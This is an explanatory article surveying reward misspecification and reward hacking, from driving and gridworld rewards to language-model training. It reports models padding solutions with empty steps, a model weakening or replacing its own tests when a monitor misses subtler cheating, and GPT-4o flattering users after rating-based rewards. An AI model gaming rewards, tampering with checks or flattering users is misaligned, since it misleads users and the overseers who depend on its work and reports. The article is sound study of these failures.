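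These anecdotes also don't show how often rewards fail. Dharna and colleagues chose the 26 anecdotes because they were surprising. Sixteen are new accounts from the researchers involved, who had little reason to send in a story about an agent that did what they expected. In the StarCraft benchmark, for example, the agents that exploited shields in one battle mastered the 13 others, but only the exploit was included in the anecdotes. Even those 14 battles can't provide a general failure rate, because they come from a single game and several were designed to require a particular trick. Measuring a failure rate requires choosing a set of rewards in advance and counting both successes and failures.

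## How common and how severe are badly designed rewards?

A badly designed reward can be called catastrophic because an agent's performance on the true objective collapses or because people are harmed. Researchers have documented many collapses, mostly in games and simulators, where nobody gets hurt. Online recommendation is a common example of real-world harm. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, cite earlier work on YouTube, which couldn't easily measure its users' well-being and optimised for things like watch time instead. Users became less satisfied, and the site recommended extreme political content to some of them. Nick Bostrom and others have argued that even a slightly wrong reward could be disastrous if it leads a powerful AI to seek power. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, remark that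 nobody had rigorously established this.

Three studies published between 2021 and 2023 examined whole sets of rewards, so they give better numbers than collections of anecdotes. None of them measured harm to people.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They studied ten of these in detail, usually writing to the researchers for missing information. They also proposed eight "sanity checks" for rewards, most of which don't require training an agent:

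| Check | Sign of trouble | Result for driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane | 13 of 19 papers, arguably 15 |
| Order of preference | The reward ranks two trips differently from almost everybody | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | Trained agents keep doing something bad that earns reward | One mild case |
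| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something that matters, such as passengers' comfort | No count |
| Double counting | Two terms cover the same outcome, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer kept adjusting the reward until the agent did well | 8 of 8 papers with information |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 papers |

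Failing any of the first four checks shows a fault in the reward. Knox and colleagues treat the other four as warnings.

To check how the rewards rank outcomes, they compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. The crash scored higher under seven of the nine rewards they could calculate. One of these, for driving through a roundabout, gives up to 5 points for every tenth of a second at a good speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so the penalty cancels only about a fifth of a second of good driving. They estimate that the car that crashes earns about 600 points and the parked car loses 50.

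The other two rewards score the parked car higher, so Knox and colleagues worked out how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. They used the break-even odds from von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. One of the two rewards, for crossing a road junction, gives +1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. They assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds, and a car that never moves runs out of time after 20.

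| Trip | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Successful crossing | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Never moving | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |
| Crash halfway | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |

If p is the chance of a successful crossing, driving and staying put are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p ≈ 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one trip in six. A crossing is only about 20 metres long, so this amounts to one crash every 110 metres.

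Under the other reward, about one crash per kilometre is acceptable, which is the strictest limit of the nine. That is still 2,000 times the crash rate Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The junction reward's collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10 to bring its limit down to that estimated rate.

These figures depend on assumed speeds and distances, and they leave out discounting, which most of the papers used in training. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply. But the assumptions would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to change the conclusion. Every one of these rewards still ranks a successful trip highest, so the result doesn't mean that the cars were trained to crash rather than arrive. The fault matters when the car can't complete the trip safely, for instance in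 a snowstorm or when it still drives poorly.

Designers have a reason to use small penalties, since a car that has just begun learning may learn never to move if it faces a penalty of 180,000. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves. The second option is temporary shaping, like Skinner's training of animals.

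*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from these eight checks. It also described some of the checks as impractical to do by hand, because nobody can list every behaviour that a driving reward might accidentally encourage.

### Thirty designers and a simple grid

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 30 people with training in reinforcement learning each had an hour to design a reward for an agent on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Most were graduate students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. The agent's task was to have just eaten on as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it couldn't eat while thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step.

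The participants had to choose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A simple choice was a reward of 1 whenever the agent had just eaten and 0 otherwise. Every available algorithm could learn from that reward, but all but one of the participants used a shaped reward instead.

Of the 30 participants' rewards, 25 had the correct optimal policy when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when food and water were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had therefore written a reward that failed to express the task.

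One of them chose these numbers:

| | Not thirsty | Thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hungry | 0.5 | −0.05 |

Suppose the agent walks from the water to the food, eats about ten times before it gets thirsty, and walks back. If the corners are three steps apart, the round trip earns about 0.7 per step. At nine steps, it earns about 0.5 per step, and the agent will usually get thirsty before it reaches the food. Standing at the water earns up to 0.5 per step without the trip, so the best policy at that distance is to stay there and go hungry. The same participant had said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go".

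Booth and colleagues attribute such mistakes mainly to a habit of judging how good each situation is by itself. Of the participants, 83% reasoned this way at some point, and only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time. For example, someone might assign a higher reward to being hungry but not thirsty than to being both, because it is a better situation, without considering that an agent can collect that reward at every step.

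Booth and colleagues also looked for *overfitting*, where a reward works well with the algorithm or settings that the designer tested it with but badly with others. For each of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was right in the easy layouts, they trained standard versions of three algorithms on every reward the participant had tried. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an earlier reward did much better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. In one case, an algorithm scored about 138,000 over all of training with a reward that the participant had rejected, and about 1,000 with the one they submitted.

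The 68% figure depends on a strict test, which counted a reward as overfitted if it lost under at least one of the three algorithms. A larger experiment without participants supports the general finding. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' true performance. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

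Professionals don't usually design rewards in one hour on a toy problem, and a designer with more time might notice an agent standing at the water. But real tasks require choosing far more than four numbers. Trial and error is also common practice. In a separate survey, 92% of 24 practitioners had used it for their most recent reward.

### Sudden failures in more capable agents

Pan and colleagues studied how the damage from a flawed reward changes as agents improve. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and flying a plane in the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each reward. In five of the nine cases, agents did worse on the true objective as they became more capable. In four of those five, performance dropped suddenly once the network passed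 a certain size.

One of the sudden drops happened in a task where cars join a motorway from a side road. The program controls some of the cars, and the others imitate human drivers. The true objective is mainly a short average journey time, but the reward is for a high average speed, which seems nearly the same. Smaller networks learned to let their cars join the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the side road and never let them join.

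Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 19 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it joins and every car slows to 27 metres per second, the average speed is 27. If it stops and the others keep going at 30, the average speed is 28.5. Stopping therefore earns a higher reward when the reward is average speed, but it makes the average journey time much worse because the stopped car never arrives.

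A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning. Comparing the flawed reward with the true reward on sample runs wouldn't have helped much in most of the other cases either, because the two tended to move in opposite directions only in the motorway example. In the others they usually rose and fell together, yet some agents still learned to raise the flawed reward while lowering the true one.

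Whether all five cases are failures depends on the true objective Pan and colleagues chose. In the insulin task, the larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they count as failures because the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. In the COVID task, the larger network kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average, but imposed restrictions before the public could see a reason for them. Some people would prefer those policies. The other three failures, all in the traffic simulator, are harder to defend.

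The researchers made all nine rewards wrong on purpose, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. The more informative result is that the other four did no such damage. In *Riverraid*, for example, a reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible still led most of the better agents to higher scores, although some exploited a bug that kept the plane from moving.

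### Rewards written or learned by programs

These counts all concern rewards that people wrote, but language models can now write rewards too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) cite several such systems. In Eureka, a language model writes the reward as program code. REvolve evolves such rewards using human feedback, and RF-Agent searches a tree of candidate rewards.

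These systems automate much of the trial and error that Booth and colleagues studied, so they may have the same problems. A program that keeps whichever reward works best with one algorithm can overfit just as a person can, and it can try many more candidates. Booth and colleagues make a similar point about earlier automated methods, which usually choose a reward first and then adjust everything else to suit it. They suggest searching for the reward and the rest together.

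An automated search for the best reward, like any other, needs a score for the true objective. If the only score available is a proxy, a better search will find rewards that exploit the proxy's flaws. The counts by Knox, Booth and their colleagues don't show whether language models make more or fewer mistakes than people when designing rewards.

Another way to avoid writing a reward is to learn it from data, such as people's judgements of an agent's behaviour. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, presented in 2025, proves that this is safe if the learned reward's average error is small enough. But a reward can seem accurate on the data and still produce a policy far worse than the best one, because training leads the agent into situations that were rare in the data.

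### Why almost every imperfect reward is hackable

Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy reward is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If there is no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*, and an agent that improves its proxy return can never lower its true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are unhackable. If the owner rewards only the attic, they are hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. Ignoring small differences in the rooms' values can also be safe or unsafe. A proxy that gives 1 for each room is safe if the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. If the kitchen is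 worth 3 instead, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen.

In these examples, the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, even the proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom becomes hackable:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic, 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clean the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen always | 0.5 | 1.5 |

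Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment of the kind they study, which has finitely many states and actions. If the agent can choose any probabilities for its actions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. A proxy that leaves out anything that matters is therefore hackable, unless it gives every policy the same return.

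A map can illustrate the proof. Each policy is a point, given by how often the agent takes each action in each state, and each reward is a direction in which policies get better. Suppose one reward improves towards the north and the other towards the north-east. A step mostly west and slightly north is better by the first reward and worse by the second. Such a step exists whenever the two directions differ, as long as the agent can move a little in every direction from where it is. Such steps still exist if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness, because both sets leave some room to move.

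If the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, the map has only separate points, one for each policy, and a useful unhackable proxy almost always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) fixes a small gap in this result by adding the condition that the points must not all lie on one line. It also extends the theory to agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. Such an agent can have the right reward and still prefer the worse of two policies because its model is wrong. With a large enough set of policies, this error is as hard to avoid as reward hacking, and even a finite list doesn't guarantee that a safe imperfect model exists.

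Hackability doesn't measure danger, though, because it includes misrankings that are tiny or that no agent would ever encounter. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. For example, a reward for washing dishes is hackable because it ranks washing the dishes above a policy that neglects them and solves climate change, but a dishwashing robot's failure to follow that policy is no cause for concern. They also wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice, with some care.

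A guarantee about fewer policies can be more useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a written reward, then compares only two policies, a trusted one and the best one under the corrected reward. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the corrected reward and the true reward don't rank these two in opposite orders. A designer needs this comparison when deciding whether to replace the trusted policy.

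### When staying close to a trusted policy isn't enough

Developers can also limit the damage from a flawed reward by penalising the agent for departing from a trusted policy. Baker and colleagues did this to preserve their Minecraft agent's skills, and developers of language models do it to keep a model in situations where its learned reward is fairly accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the penalty can fail if the reward occasionally makes enormous errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

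Write the proxy reward as V + X, where V is the true value of an outcome and X is the error. The errors are *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In symbols, for every s above 0,

eˢᵗ × P(X > t) → ∞

A chance of 1/t² meets this condition. A chance of e⁻ᵗ doesn't, and such errors are *light-tailed*.

The usual penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Suppose a new policy copies the trusted one, except that it raises the probability of some rare outcome from q to α. If α is small but much larger than q, the penalty is roughly

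α × log(α/q)

Now let the new policy produce an error of size t with probability 1/t. This raises its average proxy reward by about 1, whatever t is. The penalty depends on how rare such errors were under the trusted policy:

| Size of error (t) | New probability (1/t) | Penalty if the old probability was 1/t² | Penalty if it was e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.046 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.007 | 0.99 |
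| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00001 | 1.00 |

With light tails, this gain always carries a penalty of about 1. With heavy tails, the agent can make the penalty arbitrarily small by targeting rarer and larger errors. Even a gain of 10 or 1,000 could carry almost no penalty. The agent behaves like the trusted policy nearly all the time, so its true performance hardly changes.

"Catastrophic" therefore has a mild meaning here. The agent's measured reward rises sharply, but the agent becomes no more useful than it was before training. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent becomes worse than the trusted policy, although the rare outcomes could be harmful.

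Kwa and colleagues also prove that gradually relaxing the penalty raises true performance without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They doubt that errors are independent in practice.

They also tested two reward models for language models by scoring tens of thousands of texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for texts with unusually high scores. A language model that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by only about 0.02, for a penalty of more than 13, so the danger was probably small for these two reward models. Even where the tails are heavy, training may not find the policies that exploit them, and a designer can rule out this failure by capping the reward.

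### Safeguards and the failures they address

Many of the rewards in Booth and colleagues' experiment worked in the easy layouts but failed in the hard ones. *Inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2017, addresses this by treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. In the food-and-water grid, rewards of 0.5 and 0 for being hungry but not thirsty both lead to the right behaviour when the corners are close together, so a program can treat either as what the designer might have meant. When the corners are far apart, the two rewards lead to different behaviour, which gives the program a reason to act cautiously or ask the designer.

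*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) presents a method that lets designers write a separate reward for each environment, then combines these into a probability distribution over possible true rewards. The weak point of such methods is the assumption they need about how designers make mistakes. If a method assumes people choose rewards by working out the best policy, it will infer the wrong reward from people who simply rate how good each situation is.

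A designer can also look for problem environments before finishing the reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) does this with a program that proposes new environments where the current reward might fail. In tests with simulated designers, this improved driving rewards more than choosing environments at random or picking those that looked difficult. In one environment, a nearly empty road with two other cars, the reward led the self-driving car to crash.

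One direct way to check for a reward that ranks a crash above a parked car is to ask people which behaviour they prefer and compare their answers with the reward's ranking. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this comparison into a score for how closely the two rankings match, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* covers both hand-tuned and learned rewards. The score can mislead if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they think, and it can't reveal problems with behaviour that nobody thought to ask about.

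Because performance can drop suddenly, policies should also be checked after training. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by measuring how differently they act from a trusted policy. Each detector they tested failed on at least one task, rating a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

If the designer knows how an agent might cheat, an explicit constraint can rule that behaviour out. Osei (2026) tested a softer version of this, a fixed penalty, in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A simulated robot has 40 steps to clean four dirty squares on a grid. It can carry the dirt to a bin, one load at a time, or hide it under a rug. A sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, so hiding dirt raises the count as much as picking it up. The true objective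 counts only the dirt in the bin.

When Osei based the robot's reward on the sensor, the robot hid two loads of dirt and delivered none. Osei then subtracted 2 each time the robot hid a load, and another 2 if it was still carrying one at the end. Hiding a load now gained 1 and lost 2. The robot stopped hiding dirt and delivered two of the four loads.

The penalty fits the problem exactly, because any dirt that disappears from the sensor's view must be in the bin, under a rug or still with the robot:

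sensor's gain = loads delivered + loads hidden or still carried

For the penalised robot, the sensor gain of 3 equals the two loads in the bin plus one hidden or kept. The robot had hidden nothing, so it must have been carrying one load at the end, although Osei writes that it no longer abandoned any. By the same equation, if a strict limit stopped the robot from ever hiding or keeping more than one load, a sensor gain of 3 would guarantee at least two loads in the bin. Osei has not yet tested a strict limit.

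The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty, because the penalised robot also had 800 training attempts instead of 500, and half of its training data came from demonstrations of cleaning without cheating. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote these demonstrations during training, and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the unpenalised one, so the demonstrations were probably essential. Osei also used a single floor plan and penalised only the two ways of cheating that are possible in this small world. A robot in a real house might find a third, such as parking in front of the sensor, which this penalty wouldn't prevent.

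## Do the same failures appear when language models are trained with rewards?

Reward training has produced many of the same failures in language models as in games and robots. One model padded its solutions with empty steps because every step earned points, much as the boat in CoastRunners kept returning to the same targets. Another learned to plan at length without solving the problem. ChatGPT began flattering users after OpenAI added a reward based on user ratings.

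### A response as a series of actions

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe this as a Markov decision process:

| Term | In a language model |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the response so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Next state | The same text with the new token added |
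| Policy | The model itself |
| Reward | Usually 0 until the response ends, then a single score |
| Discount factor | Usually 1 |

The state contains everything the model has written so far, so a reward can depend on any earlier part of the response and still be Markov. The household robot needed extra memory to water a plant exactly once a day, but a model that must mention a warning exactly once can check its own text for an earlier mention. This advantage shrinks in long conversations because developers often remove the oldest text to save memory.

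With a discount factor of 1, a correct answer is worth the same after a hundred tokens as after ten thousand. At 0.999, a reward of 1 would shrink to about 0.37 after 1,000 tokens and 0.14 after 2,000, which would favour short responses. Yang and colleagues note that hardly anyone has tried such discounting. Developers usually control length by changing the reward instead. One method, ThinkPrune, gives no reward to responses over a limit and gradually lowers it, while other methods use a penalty that grows with the excess length.

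The main reward can come from a fixed rule, such as checking the answer to a maths problem. It can also come from a *reward model*, which learns to predict people's preferences, or from another language model acting as a judge. An *outcome reward* scores the final answer, while a *process reward* scores each step of reasoning. The model that gives these step scores, called a *process reward model*, can learn from steps that people have marked right or wrong, or from automatic estimates of how often a partial solution leads to a correct answer.

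Process rewards are the closest equivalent of the rewards for reaching and grasping a Lego brick. Developers also add rewards for a suitable length, a required format, a particular style or readable grammar. Yang and colleagues warn that each added reward gives the model something new to exploit. They think a single reward at the end is harder to exploit but can reward a model that gets the right answer for the wrong reasons.

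### Padding a solution with easy steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small language model on competition maths problems. They rewarded it for correct final answers and gave it a process reward for every step. The model ended up less accurate than one rewarded only for correct answers, and its solutions became much longer.

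In one problem, the model had to find the tenth term of a sequence that begins 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. Its first steps had titles such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula" and scored above 0.9. Later steps contained a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The solution's total return was 146.42.

The process reward model gave the poor later steps low scores, but the scores were all positive, so every step increased the total. At 0.13 per step, eight empty steps earn more than a single perfect step. The bonus for stepping right in the corridor had the same flaw.

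Gao and colleagues took correct solutions and either added nonsense or repeated a step. The altered solutions got higher returns than the originals, even with a penalty for length. They also tried adding a model's prediction of whether the final answer was correct to the reward. This made little difference, probably because the training program could already check the answer.

They proposed two repairs, which the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also recommends against repetition. The first subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

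reward for a step = min(score − η, 0)

With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 earns nothing and one that scores 0.13 loses 0.77, so padding lowers the return. The second repair uses the differences between the scores of neighbouring steps. Most of the scores then cancel in the sum, as potentials do, so extra steps can't raise the total indefinitely. Both repairs made training more stable in models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network).

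Since the first repair never gives a positive reward for a step, a model could also raise its return by writing fewer steps. *ExpRL* (2026) describes a similar problem after its researchers combined process rewards with a length penalty. Their program split each response into steps by its headings. Before training, responses typically had several headings, but afterwards many had one or none, which left the process reward with little to score. The researchers mainly blame the combination of the two rewards, because the number of headings fell much less in a run without the length penalty. But that run also used a different version of the model, so the comparison isn't conclusive. The model may also have kept reasoning in steps without marking them.

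### The worst step instead of the sum

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging a solution by its worst step. Researchers were already using the lowest step score to choose the best of several finished solutions, and the paper's method, PURE, extends the idea to training.

They illustrate the difference with a flawed solution from a training run. Its first three steps discuss how to approach the problem, and the other six try to solve it:

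| Step | Score | Sum from this step on | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

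Training makes steps with positive credit more likely and steps with negative credit less likely. When credit is the sum of the remaining scores, training makes all three planning steps more likely and every attempt at a solution less likely, including the two steps that scored well. The model could raise its total from 2.54 for the full solution to 2.71 by stopping after the planning steps. In experiments with summed scores, the model learned to plan without solving anything.

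Under the minimum, an extra step can't raise the score of a solution, however good the step is. Every step up to the worst one receives the worst score, and later steps receive 0 because they don't affect it. Cheng and colleagues use a smoother version in practice. They multiply each score by a weight proportional to

e^(−score/T)

and add up the results. The smaller T is, the more the lowest score dominates. In their example, where T is 1, the model's first mistake, in step 5, gets the most negative credit.

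Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step removes the reason for padding, but it can still reward a model for avoiding difficult steps. The lowest score among the three planning steps is 0.75, compared with −0.70 for the flawed attempt. A full solution scores higher than the planning steps alone only if all of its steps score above 0.75.

The experiments used about 8,000 maths problems and three base models. With summed scores, training of the main 7-billion-parameter model collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, its average on five maths tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the minimum score, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates, and the best saved version averaged 49.3%. A model rewarded only for correct answers averaged 48.3%, but the runs with process rewards needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

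After about 270 updates, the model trained on process rewards alone also failed. Its process reward kept rising while the number of correct answers dropped sharply. It had begun answering maths problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model processes a solution from left to right, so it gave these replies high scores without accounting for the missing solution that should have followed.

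Cheng and colleagues prevented this by also rewarding correct answers on a random tenth of the problems. The version trained with this combined reward averaged 53.3%, but nearly all of its lead over the other two versions came from one test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and they each scored 60%. Without AMC23, all three average between 45% and 46%. The combined reward also came first with the other two base models, by 2 to 3 percentage points, so it probably helps a little.

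Checking the final answer has weaknesses too. In a run with double the usual process reward, training collapsed within five updates when the model began producing long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct. The team tried treating such responses as wrong, but the model then produced forms of repetition that their test didn't detect.

### Rewarding progress

A process reward can also measure how much a step changes the chance of success. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, estimate this chance with a separate model, called the prover, which completes the solution many times from a given point. If the prover gets the right answer 30% of the time before a step and 50% of the time after it, the step earns 0.2. A step that makes success less likely earns a negative reward. Because these completions take a lot of computing, the researchers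 train another model to predict the changes.

Rewarding each step for the chance of success, rather than for the change in that chance, can go badly wrong. Suppose a strong prover solves a problem 95% of the time from the question alone. If the model restates the question, the chance stays at 95%, so the step earns 0.95, and the model can earn another 0.95 by restating it again. If only the change counted, each restatement would earn 0. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded models for the chance of success with strong provers, the models learned to rephrase the question and never solved it.

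These rewards work like potential-based shaping, with the chance of success as the potential and no discounting. When they are added up, the intermediate chances cancel, leaving the final chance minus the starting chance, p₀. A complete solution's chance of being correct is either 1 or 0, so a correct solution earns a total of 1 − p₀ and an incorrect one earns −p₀, however many steps it has. The final potential does no harm here because it equals the outcome reward.

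The resemblance is not exact in training. Setlur and colleagues credit each step with only its own change, plus the model's own chance of success after that step, whereas a return would credit the step with all the changes that follow it. The policy invariance theorem therefore doesn't directly cover their method.

The choice of prover also matters. If the model serves as its own prover, the process reward adds nothing, because a standard policy gradient method already accounts for how each step changes the model's chance of success. A very strong prover almost always succeeds and a very weak one almost never does, so most steps barely change either prover's chance of success. The most useful prover lies in between and can be weaker than the model in training. Setlur and colleagues tried provers with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and the smaller one worked better for training models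 of both sizes.

Adding the reward for progress made these models over 7% more accurate than outcome rewards alone, and the smaller model learned about six times as fast. It also solved some problems that it had failed to solve in 256 attempts before training. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to better exploration. An outcome reward discourages every step of a failed solution, whereas a reward for progress can still encourage the good steps.

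Later papers have used potentials more explicitly. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, rewards the difference between potentials estimated before and after part of a task. It presents the invariance theorem as an argument that its method is sound, not a guarantee, because the potential is only an estimate and the training program rescales rewards within groups of responses. *Length Value Model* (2026) uses a potential to reward progress towards the end of a response without directly rewarding shortness. It recommends keeping the potential fixed during training, as the classical guarantee assumes.

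### Why DeepSeek chose simple rules

The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided process rewards when it trained its reasoning model R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model received two equally weighted rewards, one for accuracy and one for putting its reasoning between the required markers. A program checked accuracy by comparing maths answers with the correct ones or running code on test cases.

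DeepSeek had found that learned reward models, whether they scored outcomes or individual steps, were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. With the simple rules, R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer and checked earlier steps more often, although the rules did not directly reward either.

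This is consistent with the successes of process rewards, which came from smaller models and shorter runs. The process-only model in *Stop Summation* failed after 270 updates, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400. The updates aren't directly comparable, but a reward that works for a few hundred updates could fail in a run as long as DeepSeek's.

Rules don't work well for tasks such as writing, where no program can check the result. For its later model, R1, DeepSeek therefore trained a reward model to judge helpfulness. Its precautions included comparing responses of similar length so that the reward model wouldn't favour longer ones. Even so, training on this reward for too long raised the reward model's scores while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek limited rewards of this kind to the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

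R1-Zero also tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek discouraged this in R1 with a bonus equal to the share of words in the intended language. To measure the bonus's effect, DeepSeek trained a model with 7 billion parameters with and without it. The model kept to one language with the bonus, while the mixing grew steadily worse without it. The bonus left maths performance about the same and made coding slightly worse.

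The language bonus rewards readable reasoning, which DeepSeek wanted for its own sake and not as a hint toward another goal. The loss in coding was therefore a tradeoff for readability.

### How user ratings helped make ChatGPT a flatterer

A reward also contributed to a failure in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that powered ChatGPT, and it became noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company warned that such behaviour could pose risks to mental health, and it began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

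The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI also said its changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

Made-up scores show how that can happen:

| Response | Primary reward | User rating | Total |
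|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Flattery | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The total reward favours flattery even though the primary reward still favours honest criticism. A designer could check each reward separately, find both usually sensible, and still miss the problem with their sum.

Ratings also arrive too early to reflect some kinds of harm. A user may give a thumbs-up to a response that enthusiastically supports quitting their job, then regret quitting a month later. If training treats each response as a complete attempt, the regret can't affect that response's return. OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

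OpenAI had not caught the problem in its tests before the release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company had asked testers to focus on tone and style, without specifically mentioning sycophancy. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users had liked it in trials comparing it with the previous version. The trials had the same weakness as the new reward, since both relied on users' immediate reactions.

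OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and OpenAI expanded it after the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the first version "relatively thin". To find out how much the ratings contributed, OpenAI would have to compare the update with an otherwise identical one trained without them. The ratings were a second proxy for what users want, and OpenAI gave them too much weight. They were not shaping in the strict sense, because they judged the whole response instead of progress towards an answer.

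### Penalties for cheating

Punishing a model for cheating is also a form of reward shaping, because the penalty changes the reward. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such penalties work when a monitor catches only some of the cheating.

In the main experiment, the model had to solve a number puzzle by combining given integers to reach a target. It returned a solution along with a program to test it, and earned the full reward if the solution passed that test. It could therefore cheat by weakening the test or by swapping the puzzle for an easier one. The monitor detected only the crudest kind of cheating, in which the model replaced the test with one that always passes.

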